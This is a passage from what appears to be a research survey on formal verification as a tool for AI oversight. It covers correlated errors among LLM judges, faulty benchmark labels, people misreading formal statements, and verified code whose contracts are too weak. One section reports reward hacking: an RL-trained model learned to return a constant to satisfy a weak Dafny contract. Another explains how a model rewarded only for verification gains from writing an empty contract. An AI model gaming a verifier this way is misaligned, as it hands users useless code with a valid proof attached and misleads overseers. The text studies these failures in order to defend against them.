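Retries can also damage correct work. When a judge wrongly rejects a faithful statement, the system revises it, and the revision may be unfaithful and still pass. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, work out how much harm an extra check can do in this way. Suppose that before anyone adds the check, a share w of requirements ends with a wrong statement accepted and a share c ends with a correct one accepted. If the system would produce the same series of attempts either way, the new share of wrong acceptances lies between

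> m·w and w + c·f

where m and f are the new check's rates of misses and false alarms on the statements that the old system would have returned. For example, if w is 5%, c is 80%, m is 40% and f is 10%, the new share could be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The upper figure is a worst case, in which every correct statement that the check rejects leads to a wrong one that passes. A check with no false alarms can never make things worse.

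Xu and colleagues also tested a system that keeps any revision that brings a statement closer to compiling. It sometimes kept revisions that its judges had flagged for changing the statement's meaning. This is another way that pressure to compile can produce unfaithful statements.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding more judges seems like a natural remedy. If two judges each missed 10% of unfaithful statements independently, both would miss only 1%.

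Zhang and colleagues' second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted across all the systems they tested, so requiring both judges removed only 17. The researchers do not treat this agreement as independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this tendency on general benchmarks and finds that it is stronger among more accurate models.

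Newer judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the actual number and ρ is the correlation:

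> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

If the same correlation of 0.56 applied to missed errors in formal statements, two judges that each missed 10% of errors would both miss about 6% of them (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9). If their misses were independent, they would both miss only 1%.

Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, but people disagree about many of these pairs, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings.

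Neither experiment used formal statements, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But both used models from several companies, which suggests that choosing judges from different companies is not enough. Hossain and colleagues raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six leading ones. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own. Weaker judges make different mistakes, but also more of them. This is a reason to combine judges with numerical and vacuity checks, which do not depend on how a model interprets the statement.

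### Errors in the benchmarks

All these scores depend on labels and reference formalizations that people or models wrote, and many of those are wrong too.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems, using programs that look for known traps. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula's meaning can change if a translator forgets to exclude such cases. The programs produced 4,833 findings across about 10,000 problems.

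Most of these findings are warnings that somebody still has to investigate. In 398 cases, the programs could certify a fault mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradict each other. More than half of these faults come from one benchmark, ProverBench, mainly because its files declare axioms that a prover could cite instead of writing a proof.

Neither total is an error rate, because the audit counts faults separately in each of 13 published versions of the five benchmarks. Seven of these are versions of miniF2F, so the same fault can be counted several times.

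The certified count also misses many faults, because the programs look for specific ones and most mismatches can be found only by comparing the statement with the original problem. In the original version of ProofNet, the programs certified only 5 faults. *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a judge model and human review to check 367 ProofNet statements, and found 204 (56%) unfaithful. Of these, 104 were mathematically false, and the other 100 were not false but did not match the original problem. The same method found unfaithful statements in six other benchmarks, at rates from 4.8% to 60.0%.

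Defective statements can raise or lower theorem-proving scores. A false statement has no proof, so no prover can validly prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, and two provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove, which raises scores, and scores fell when the provers were tested on a corrected version of ProofNet. The prover Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and people noticed the mistake only after it found a trivial proof.

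BEq, GTED and similar methods mark a faithful translation as wrong when the reference is unfaithful. Under a test that tracked meaning exactly, a perfect translator could match at most 44% of the references in the original ProofNet. A translator that repeated the references' mistakes would score higher. An and colleagues found that defective references make good and bad translation systems look more alike than they are.

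Wrong labels also distort the measured accuracy of judges. In an earlier, 400-statement version of the *Beyond Compilation* data, Mei and Douglas had an expert review the statements that were labeled correct but that their combined checks had flagged. Nearly two thirds of the flags pointed to real defects, 18 in the translations and 43 in the source statements. The checks had also accepted three statements labeled incorrect, and Mei and Douglas would relabel two of them as correct. They were reviewing flags from their own method, but if they are right, the original labels made the method look less accurate than it was.

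When the source statement is false, a judge may score literal translations and repairs inconsistently. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 added missing conditions to three false textbook statements, while GPT-6 Astra translated them literally. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected the repairs and gave the literal translations a score of 10. For a fourth false statement, it accepted the repair and rejected the literal translation.

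Models can help find bad labels, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of error in 92 problems with known faults. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Most problems had few of the six types, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produced more false flags than correct ones, as the formula for rejections predicts.

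Human labels are more reliable, but they also contain errors. Lean later showed that at least three translations approved by a majority of reviewers in the audits by Zhang and colleagues were unfaithful. The judges had correctly rejected two of these, but the audits counted those rejections as false alarms. Such mistakes matter little when 30% of translations are wrong. But if only one accepted translation in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers mislabel one in 50, most of the translations they mark as wrong will be correct.

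## Whether people can read the formal statement correctly

Formal verification helps with oversight only if a person can check the formal statement once a machine has checked the proof. Researchers have tested this on mathematicians, programmers, students and members of the public. People in every group made mistakes, often without noticing.

### A familiar symbol with an unfamiliar meaning

The matrix exercise from *Beyond Compilation* shows how a trained reader can go wrong. The exercise is to prove that a nonempty set G of square matrices contains the identity matrix I if it is closed under products and inverses. On paper, the proof takes one line: if A is in G, then so is its inverse A⁻¹, and so is their product, which is I. In ordinary notation, the Lean translation is:

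> If G is not empty, AB is in G whenever A and B are, and A⁻¹ is in G whenever A is, then I is in G.

This matches the exercise almost word for word, but it is false in Lean because Mathlib defines A⁻¹ as the zero matrix when A has no inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions without containing I.

Zhang and colleagues had three people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science score the translation from 0 to 10, where 9 or more meant faithful. They gave it 10, 5 and 2. The two who rejected it had noticed the convention about singular matrices. A reader who takes A⁻¹ in its usual sense has no reason to object. Repairing the statement would require adding that every matrix in G is invertible.

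Mathlib has many such conventions, for the same reason that it assigns the zeta function a value at 1: a function in Lean must return a value for every input. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list three that often cause trouble in benchmarks. Each one makes some ordinary claim false:

| Expression in Lean | Value | Claim that becomes false | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/0 | 0 | If a/b = 0, then a = 0 | a = 2, b = 0 |
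| 2 − 3, for natural numbers | 0 | If n − 3 = 0, then n = 3 | n = 2 |
| √−1, for real numbers | 0 | If √x = 0, then x = 0 | x = −1 |

These conventions don't make Lean's logic unsound, and they save authors from proving that b is not zero every time they write a/b. But writing a/b on paper implies that b is not zero, whereas a reader of Lean has to check whether the statement includes that condition.

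An overlooked zero can also make a theorem vacuous. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench involves the smallest period of a repeating sequence, and an early Lean version required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and every sequence matches itself when shifted by 0 places. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and anyone could prove the theorem without solving the problem.

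### Definitions behind a short statement

A short statement can also depend on definitions that a reader never sees. Another translation in the study by Zhang and colleagues used Mathlib's term "HasSum" for the assumption that a series has a certain sum. In a textbook, a series has a sum if adding its terms in the given order approaches a limit. HasSum is stricter and requires the same limit in every order. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … has the sum ln 2 in the textbook sense but does not satisfy HasSum, because rearranging its terms can change the total. The Lean theorem therefore covered fewer series than the original. Two of the three reviewers and both judge models accepted it, and only a later check with Lean revealed the error.

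HasSum depends on Mathlib's definition of a limit, which uses filters. Filters let one definition cover two-sided limits, one-sided limits and limits at infinity, but few people meet them in a first calculus course. The full meaning of a one-line statement may therefore be spread over many files.

Mathlib also changes. It had no definition of a perfect set, a notion from topology, when ProofNet first included a statement about them, so ProofNet spelled out the condition. A later version of the statement uses Mathlib's new term "Perfect" instead. This is easier to read for someone who knows the term, but anyone else has to look it up. Mathematicians treat the two versions as interchangeable, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent.

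### How often reviewers agree

The matrix scores were unusually far apart, but reviewers in that study often disagreed. The three reviewers judged Aristotle's translations of 60 randomly sampled textbook statements (one translation was missing). Any two reviewers agreed on whether a translation was faithful 75.9% to 91.1% of the time, depending on the pair.

Reviewers agreed less on harder cases. On 69 translations that compiled but that a judge model had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed 69.6% to 74.6% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most of these translations were unfaithful, and two reviewers who rejected most of them would often agree even if they were guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs scored 0.12 to 0.27.

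Some reviewers were stricter than others. Of the agent's 67 rejected translations, one reviewer found 22 faithful and another found 18. The third scored 62 of them and found 8 faithful. A majority vote gives a single answer in such cases but hides how uncertain that answer is. In the random sample, all three reviewers scored 44 translations that the judge models had accepted, but unanimously approved only 32 of them.

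Reviewers can also read a statement the same way and still disagree about whether it is faithful. One exercise was to show that a map between groups is an injective homomorphism. The Lean statement claimed only that the map is injective, because Mathlib's definition of the map already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. The reviewers scored it 7, 10 and 6. More training in Lean would not settle this disagreement, which is about whether a property counts as stated when a definition supplies it. A supervisor would need a rule for such cases before the review begins.

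### Checking rules for a robot

A supervisor might have to read more than mathematical statements. Engineers often describe how a robot should behave in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Many researchers have called such specifications easy for people to interpret. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made claims of this kind, and none had tested the claims on anyone but the papers' own authors.

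Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran such a test with 62 adults. Most came from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification that limited where the blue team's robot could go. The specification was written in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that can include times and measurements. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every route that met it would win the game. For example, a specification that required the robot to bring back the flag but did not forbid it from running into an opponent would be invalid.

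Each participant judged 30 cases and chose among three answers:

- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no route can meet it.
- It is invalid because it allows a route that loses.

The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented version in English, and a decision tree. Participants averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing. They preferred the English version, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. The formulas were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

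Participants also judged specifications valid more often than not, even when the specification allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking after finding one winning route. For oversight, approving a specification that permits a failure is a more dangerous mistake than rejecting a valid one. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

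The participants were new to the task and had only brief instruction, so a professional reviewer would probably do better. But the game was much simpler than most real uses of a robot.

Some of the errors could have come from unfamiliar symbols. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested people who already knew linear temporal logic, a simpler relative. When participants translated formulas into English, two groups of students got 23% and 24% of the answers wrong, and a group of researchers got 15% wrong. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for both student groups and 28% for the researchers. These results favour having a model write the specification and a person read it. Greenman and colleagues picked questions likely to reveal misunderstandings, so the error rates for ordinary formulas may be lower.

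One of the formulas was about a red light:

> Always, if the light is on, then it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that.

Several people described this formula as a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies it, just as the empty list satisfies the ordering clause for sorting. People also often misread "until". In this logic, "the alarm sounds until somebody presses the button" guarantees that somebody will eventually press the button. About half of one group of 57 students missed this.

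### Plain-language explanations

A plain-language explanation next to the formal statement could help people read it. The English format in the robot experiment did not measurably help. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested explanations more directly, with 86 Python programmers.

The programmers read assertions, which are conditions that a program checks while it runs. One of the paper's examples is for a function that should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. In words, a model might write this assertion:

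> If the function's answer is True, the list contains two different values that are closer together than the threshold.

It has two faults:

- **It is too strict.** For the list [2, 2] and a threshold of 1, the right answer is True, because the two numbers are 0 apart. But the list has no two different values, so the assertion fails.
- **It is too weak.** If the answer is False, the assertion checks nothing, so a function that always returns False would pass.

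In the experiment, an assertion counted as incorrect if it failed for some correct answer, as in the first fault. Programmers recognised correct assertions 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, and they were about equally confident in both cases. They also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour, which relates to the second fault. Their ratings rose only slightly with the number of bugs the assertion could catch (correlation 0.18).

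Most of the assertions came with an English comment meant to explain them, but overall the comments did not improve accuracy. Poor comments, which added or left out conditions, led to worse judgments than accurate ones did. They also made programmers more confident than having no comment at all, with an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. Older models wrote the comments, and a current model would probably write fewer poor ones. But when 10 other programmers thought aloud as they worked, they often compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause, and an accurate comment does little to change that habit.

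Even an accurate explanation may leave out the detail that matters. "G is closed under products and inverses" is a natural description of the faulty matrix statement, but it would mislead a reader in the same way as the Lean version. A useful explanation would have to add that Lean defines the inverse of a singular matrix as zero. The back-translations that judge models use can lose details for the same reason.

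### Examples of what a statement allows

A concrete example can reveal an error in a formal statement that an explanation obscures. Someone who sees that the set containing only the zero matrix meets the hypotheses can realise that something is wrong without knowing Mathlib's conventions.

Asking people to find such examples themselves has not worked well. In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people a similar game with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. Some participants had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that each route met the specification. Accuracy was 67% for people who drew routes with this feedback, 66% for those who drew them without it, and 62% for those who drew none. The differences were not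 statistically significant. People who drew routes took nearly twice as long, and without feedback, a third of their routes broke the specification they were meant to illustrate.

Three winning routes don't prove that a specification is valid, because a single losing route is enough to prove it invalid. Hurley and colleagues therefore suggest that software should find edge cases, meaning behaviour that only just meets the specification, and show them to the reviewer, but they did not test this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' programs already search for values that make mathematical statements false, and could supply some of the examples.

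Examples could also help when a request has two readings. For "sort the employees by age", a program could construct a list with two people of the same age and ask whether they may swap places. The person would then answer a question about employees rather than logic. This works only for readings that a person or model has already thought of. Siu and colleagues similarly propose that people choose among several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one, which might counter the tendency to say yes.

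### Shared definitions and expert review

Another way to reduce how much people must read is to reuse definitions that experts have already reviewed. Mei and Douglas require each special function in their library to have a single definition, which every theorem uses. They also link each definition to a numerical routine, so every formula that passes the numerical check is further evidence that the definition is right.

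However, reviewed definitions help only readers who know what they mean. The matrix inverse is defined in a carefully reviewed library, and it still misled one of the three reviewers. Warnings can make such conventions visible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' programs try to prove that the divisor in each division they find cannot be zero, and warn the reader when they cannot prove it. Some warnings are false alarms, because the condition that rules out zero may appear in a form that the program does not recognise.

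Careful reading by an expert finds errors that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review of 300 problems, each with a condition that a program's output must meet and a test that a computer can run to check it. The researchers also tried to prove that the condition and the test always agree. One of them, who had experience with Lean, then read every problem without help from a model, using a fixed set of questions. Only this reading uncovered 9 of the 14 wrong specifications found. All 9 already had a proof that the condition and test agreed, because the test repeated the mistake. Nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed, and few projects can have an expert read everything.

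Mei and Douglas save their experts for the doubtful cases. When a statement fails a check, an AI agent corrects simple faults, such as a wrong sign, and the corrected statement goes through the checks again. Other agents analyse the remaining cases and pass the hard ones to a person. Only an expert can approve a statement that still fails, for instance because the source has a misprint. The project completed around 1,000 entries in two person-months. Its chapter-by-chapter count lists proofs for 1,142 equations but verified statements for only 641, so checking the statements lagged behind proving them.

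This arrangement has two weaknesses. Experts never see a faulty statement that passes every check, so somebody should also review a random sample of the accepted statements. Reviewers also agree least on doubtful cases, as Zhang and colleagues found, so a single expert's verdict is least reliable on the cases sent to experts.

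## Verified code and the incentive to write weak specifications

When an AI model writes software, the formal statement that somebody has to review is usually a contract, the specification for one piece of a program. A contract with fewer conditions is easier to satisfy, so a model rewarded each time its code passes verification can gain from every condition the contract leaves out.

### How a verifier checks a program

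A contract has preconditions, which the input must meet before the program runs, and postconditions, which the output must meet afterwards. Dafny marks them with the words "requires" and "ensures". Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, discuss a Dafny program that finds the largest number in an array. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
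  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" and "ensures" lines are the contract. If the array is not empty, the result m must be at least as large as every element.

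The loop is the difficult part, because an array can have any length and the verifier cannot try them all. The programmer therefore adds loop invariants, which are conditions that hold before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Dafny turns the program and its annotations into a list of obligations, or claims that need proof. The main ones are:

1. The invariants hold at the start. At that point i is 0, so there are no earlier elements to compare with m.
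2. Each pass preserves them. Suppose m is at least as large as the first i elements. If a[i] is larger than m, the program replaces m with a[i], and otherwise it leaves m alone. Either way, m is now at least as large as the first i + 1 elements.
3. The postcondition holds at the end. The loop stops when i reaches the length of the array, and by then the invariant about m covers every element.

Dafny must also show that a[0] exists, which follows from the precondition, and that the loop eventually stops.

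An SMT solver checks each obligation by searching for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the obligation, and the program verifies once the solver has proved them all. A person or a model can also prove the obligations in Lean. As *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) points out, SMT solvers are faster, but they offer no recourse when they run out of time.

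Nobody needs to review the invariants, since a wrong one only makes the proof fail. The contract does need a careful reader, and this one is too weak because it does not require m to be in the array. Given [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the program above returns 5, but the contract would also allow 100. A program that added up all the elements would return 14, and with suitable invariants it would verify too. The missing line is:

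```
ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
```

A weak contract causes trouble even when the code is right. When another program calls Max, the verifier uses only Max's contract, not its code. If the calling program relies on m being one of the elements, and the contract doesn't guarantee this, nobody can prove the calling program correct.

Preconditions can weaken a contract as well. With "requires false", no input would ever meet the precondition, so any code at all would verify.

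### Proofs for 123 libraries

Verification used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification firm, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

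The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. Each library has small test programs that pass an input to its code and check whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into formal specifications. Each specification covers all inputs up to a limit, not just the many that the original test tried, and the proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

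EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 MB. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file. They cover machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

According to RBC-Ukraine, the project uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination a fuzzer would be unlikely to try. Claude patched bugs it found and then proved the new version safe.

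These specifications are harder to get wrong than most. The fuzz tests existed before the project, so Claude did not choose which parts of each library to examine. The property is also the same for every library, so a person has to understand "no crash" only once instead of 123 times.

But it is a narrow property. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it would satisfy the specification. A patch could also remove a crash by making the decoder refuse certain valid files, and the proof would not show that the decoder had lost a feature.

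The proof of seL4 established much more: that the kernel's code behaves as a detailed description of the kernel requires. The comparison with 20 person-years therefore shows how much less effort a proof now takes, but not that Claude completed 123 proofs equivalent to seL4's. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. Keles also points out that proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler but leave the models of the processor and Linux in the trusted base.

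Other projects have verified more than the absence of crashes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how a team and its AI agents verified the messaging app Signal's compiled encryption code against a specification of what the code should compute. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to connect the machine code to the models of the processor and operating system, and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. According to Inc. Russia, a different group used an AI tool to verify a Signal protocol in half a day for under $500, while a similar task had once taken three specialists five months.

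### Whole repositories

Benchmarks give a better idea of what models can do on software that nobody selected for success. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system built around Anthropic's model Fable 5. EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of short verified programs. The paper also introduces a harder benchmark, AEGIS, made by translating solutions to programming puzzles from Rust into Lean. The translated programs use fixed-size numbers, so a proof has to rule out overflow as well as wrong answers. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements, with 30 minutes for each. AEGIS deliberately includes false statements, which can't be proved, so this figure may understate what the system can do.

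Larger projects are harder because a change in one file can break proofs in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) turns 43 real software projects into Lean tasks with 2,705 fixed specifications in total. An agent has to write the code for every function and prove every specification. The best agent fully solved 27 of the projects but could not prove a single specification in the hardest ones. Ten projects remained unsolved by any agent, even when the agents were given the code and only had to write the proofs. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building the shared intermediate results they needed.

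An example from *Vero* also shows how a specification can depend on code that the agent writes. In words, one specification for a banking program is:

> If an account does not exist, then its balance is 0 once the program has created it.

The agent also writes the function that checks whether an account exists. If that function always returned "yes", the condition would never apply, and any code for creating accounts would satisfy the specification. For the Python projects, which started without formal specifications, Ye and colleagues made sure that several specifications constrain each function. A function that always returned "yes" would probably violate one of the others.

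In *Vero* the agents receive their specifications, but in ordinary development they get a vague description of a problem. Ma and colleagues studied this situation with 500 issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, they built a specification, a corrected program in a formal language and a proof.

One of the issues concerned matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which sometimes cut off the top of a histogram. The specification describes the box that the chart must fit into:

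- every point of the chart lies inside the box
- each side of the box touches at least one point.

Without the condition about the sides, a program could return an enormous box and shrink the histogram to a dot. The weak contract for Max has the same fault, because it allows any large enough number.

Ma and colleagues gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the patches that passed all of a project's hidden tests were still wrong for some input. As measured by those tests, the model resolved 85.0% of the issues without a formal specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

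Most of the specifications that failed an audit covered only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the audited specifications passed, but their failure rates of 51% for resolved issues and 92% for unresolved ones would mean fewer than half passed.

These results depend on specifications that Ma and colleagues treat as correct. An agent wrote them with access to the accepted fix and the hidden tests, which nobody has when the software is new. The specifications also cover only the changed code. The proofs rely on axioms about the existing functions that the new code calls, and Ma and colleagues tested these axioms on many inputs but did not prove them.

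### A model that learned to answer zero

Claude had nothing to gain from the weak specifications it wrote for *SWE-PROOF*, but a model can gain from writing them when a verifier's result determines which behaviour training reinforces.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write Dafny programs. The tasks came from the vericoding benchmark, a collection of programming problems with formal specifications. There were 618 for training and 265 for testing, and each had a description in English, a contract and an empty space for the program. The model wrote eight programs for each training task and received a score for every one:

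- 1 if the program verified
- 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify
- 0 in all other cases, including any attempt to change the contract or switch off verification.

The training method compares the eight programs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If one program scores 1 and the other seven score 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The program that scored 1 is then 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so training pushes the model strongly towards writing similar programs. The push is equally strong whether the program solves the problem or exploits a gap in the contract.

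The average score on the test tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. Programs that failed to verify could still receive partial credit of up to 0.1, so at the peak between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.

Tan then read the model's answers to five test tasks that the system had logged throughout training. They had become short, and they hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. One task was about packing cowbells, and its contract had a single postcondition:

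```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's entire program was:

```
result := 0;
```

Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm. The file already contained a function, RemainingFarmArea, that computed this area as a·b − a − b + 1. The postcondition required the result to equal that function's value, and the model's solution just called the function.

The verifier correctly accepted both programs. Zero is not negative, so the cowbell program meets its contract for every input, and the verifier does not check the English description. Tan's safeguards against cheating also had nothing to detect, because the model had not changed either contract.

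For oversight, the cowbell program is much worse than the farm program. Anyone who ran the cowbell program would get a useless answer with a valid proof attached. The farm program returns the right area, provided the function in the file is right. It harms training instead, because the model earned full marks without learning how to solve the problem.

Five tasks are too few to show how often this happened. As a rough guide, a hand review of the vericoding benchmark found that about a tenth of the specifications were too weak and a further sixth were poor translations. If a tenth of Tan's tasks accepted a constant answer, a model could raise its average score by up to 0.1 by exploiting them. That is over four times its score before training, so the exploit would have offered a large gain early on. But it would explain less than a fifth of the final score. The rest must have come from things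 such as answers already in the file, a better grasp of Dafny's syntax and some real progress, and Tan did not measure how much each contributed.

Tan then cleaned the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated tasks from the whole benchmark for faithfulness, difficulty and how much of the answer they gave away, and Tan kept 1,149 of 2,334. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the source used in the original experiment were kept, although Tan removed some just because they were too easy. In a new training run on the cleaned data, the average test score peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. These lower scores may be more accurate, but the new tasks were also harder.

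When a larger model could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times, the share of test tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Some of these solutions may also have exploited their contracts, because the filter still allowed tasks that gave away part of the answer and a judge model had done the rating.

The incentive is stronger when the model also writes the contract. Huang and colleagues consider a model that is given a finished program and must add a contract the program meets. It can always write "ensures true", which every program satisfies. If the reward depends only on verification, this empty contract gets the same reward as an accurate one, with no risk that the proof will fail. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in the Inc. Russia report that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

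### Fixing the specification in advance

The obvious precaution is to settle the specification before the model writes any code and stop the model from changing it. Vero's grader takes only the parts that an agent was allowed to edit and copies them into a fresh version of the project, so changes anywhere else have no effect. It also rejects proofs that use unapproved axioms. In AEGIS, one agent writes each statement and a different agent tries to prove it, so the prover cannot choose an easier statement.

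This only helps if the specification is good. The model exploited the cowbell contract even though it was fixed in advance. In AEGIS, the agent that writes the statements sees the finished program, so it could mistake a bug for intended behaviour.

### Trying wrong programs and wrong answers

A good specification should reject bad programs, and this can be tested. Ma and colleagues first check that the original, faulty code fails to verify. They then make small changes to the correct program, such as replacing one operator with another, and check that nearly all of the altered versions fail too.

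Such a test would expose the weak contract for Max. If the program starts with m := a[0] + 1 instead of m := a[0], it returns 4 for the array [3] and still verifies. A person who saw this would soon realise that the contract does not require m to be in the array.

Researchers can also test a specification directly on pairs of inputs and outputs, without a program or a proof. This appears to be more reliable than having a model judge the specification. In Verus-SpecGym, a benchmark of specifications for the Rust verifier Verus, a judge model missed about a quarter of the failures that execution caught.

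Tests of this kind find only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. They also need a source of correct answers. Ma and colleagues had an accepted fix for every issue, but a person who asks for new software has nothing similar. And a computer cannot run every specification, since a condition such as one that begins "for every integer" may require infinitely many checks.

### Looking for trivial programs

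AlphaVerus, a system that produces verified programs in Verus, has a model search for a trivial program that satisfies the specification, and discards the specification if the model finds one. This is well suited to the failures that Tan observed, since "return 0" is among the first programs anyone would try on the cowbell task. It would also catch a sorting specification that contains only the ordering clause.

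But many weak specifications have no trivial solution. No constant satisfies the contract for Max, because an array can always contain a larger number. To exploit that contract, a program has to compute something from the array, such as the sum of its elements, and a search for very simple programs may stop before finding one that does. The search can also flag a sound specification, because some correct programs are very simple. The correct solution to the farm task is a single line of arithmetic, and it would be a mistake to discard the specification for that reason.

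### Rewarding precise contracts

Huang and colleagues' method, SpecRL, changes the reward so that empty contracts no longer earn one. It runs a program on various inputs, records the real outputs and replaces them with wrong ones. A contract that verifies earns a reward based on the share of these wrong outputs that it rules out.

For Max, they use a version of the program that returns −1 for an empty array, and four wrong outputs:

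| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Does the weak contract reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | No |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | No |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | No |

The weak contract rejects only the 3, which is smaller than some of the elements, and scores 0.25. It accepts 99 for the empty array because its precondition excludes empty arrays, which leaves the output unconstrained in that case. A contract that also requires m to be one of the elements of any non-empty array scores 0.75. "Ensures true" rejects nothing and scores 0. The model can improve its score one clause at a time, whereas the verifier alone would give all three contracts the same result.

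On a benchmark unlike the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote contracts that verified about 50% more often, in relative terms, than those from a model trained only to imitate examples. Its score for ruling out wrong outputs was about 26% higher.

However, SpecRL treats the program's own outputs as correct. Suppose somebody meant to write Max but wrote a program that returns the smallest element. SpecRL would then treat 1 as the correct output for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and a contract that precisely described the smallest element would earn full marks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure concerns the program, not its author's intent. The measure is therefore useful for describing code that people already trust, but it cannot show that new code does what somebody asked for.

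### Proving the specification or its negation

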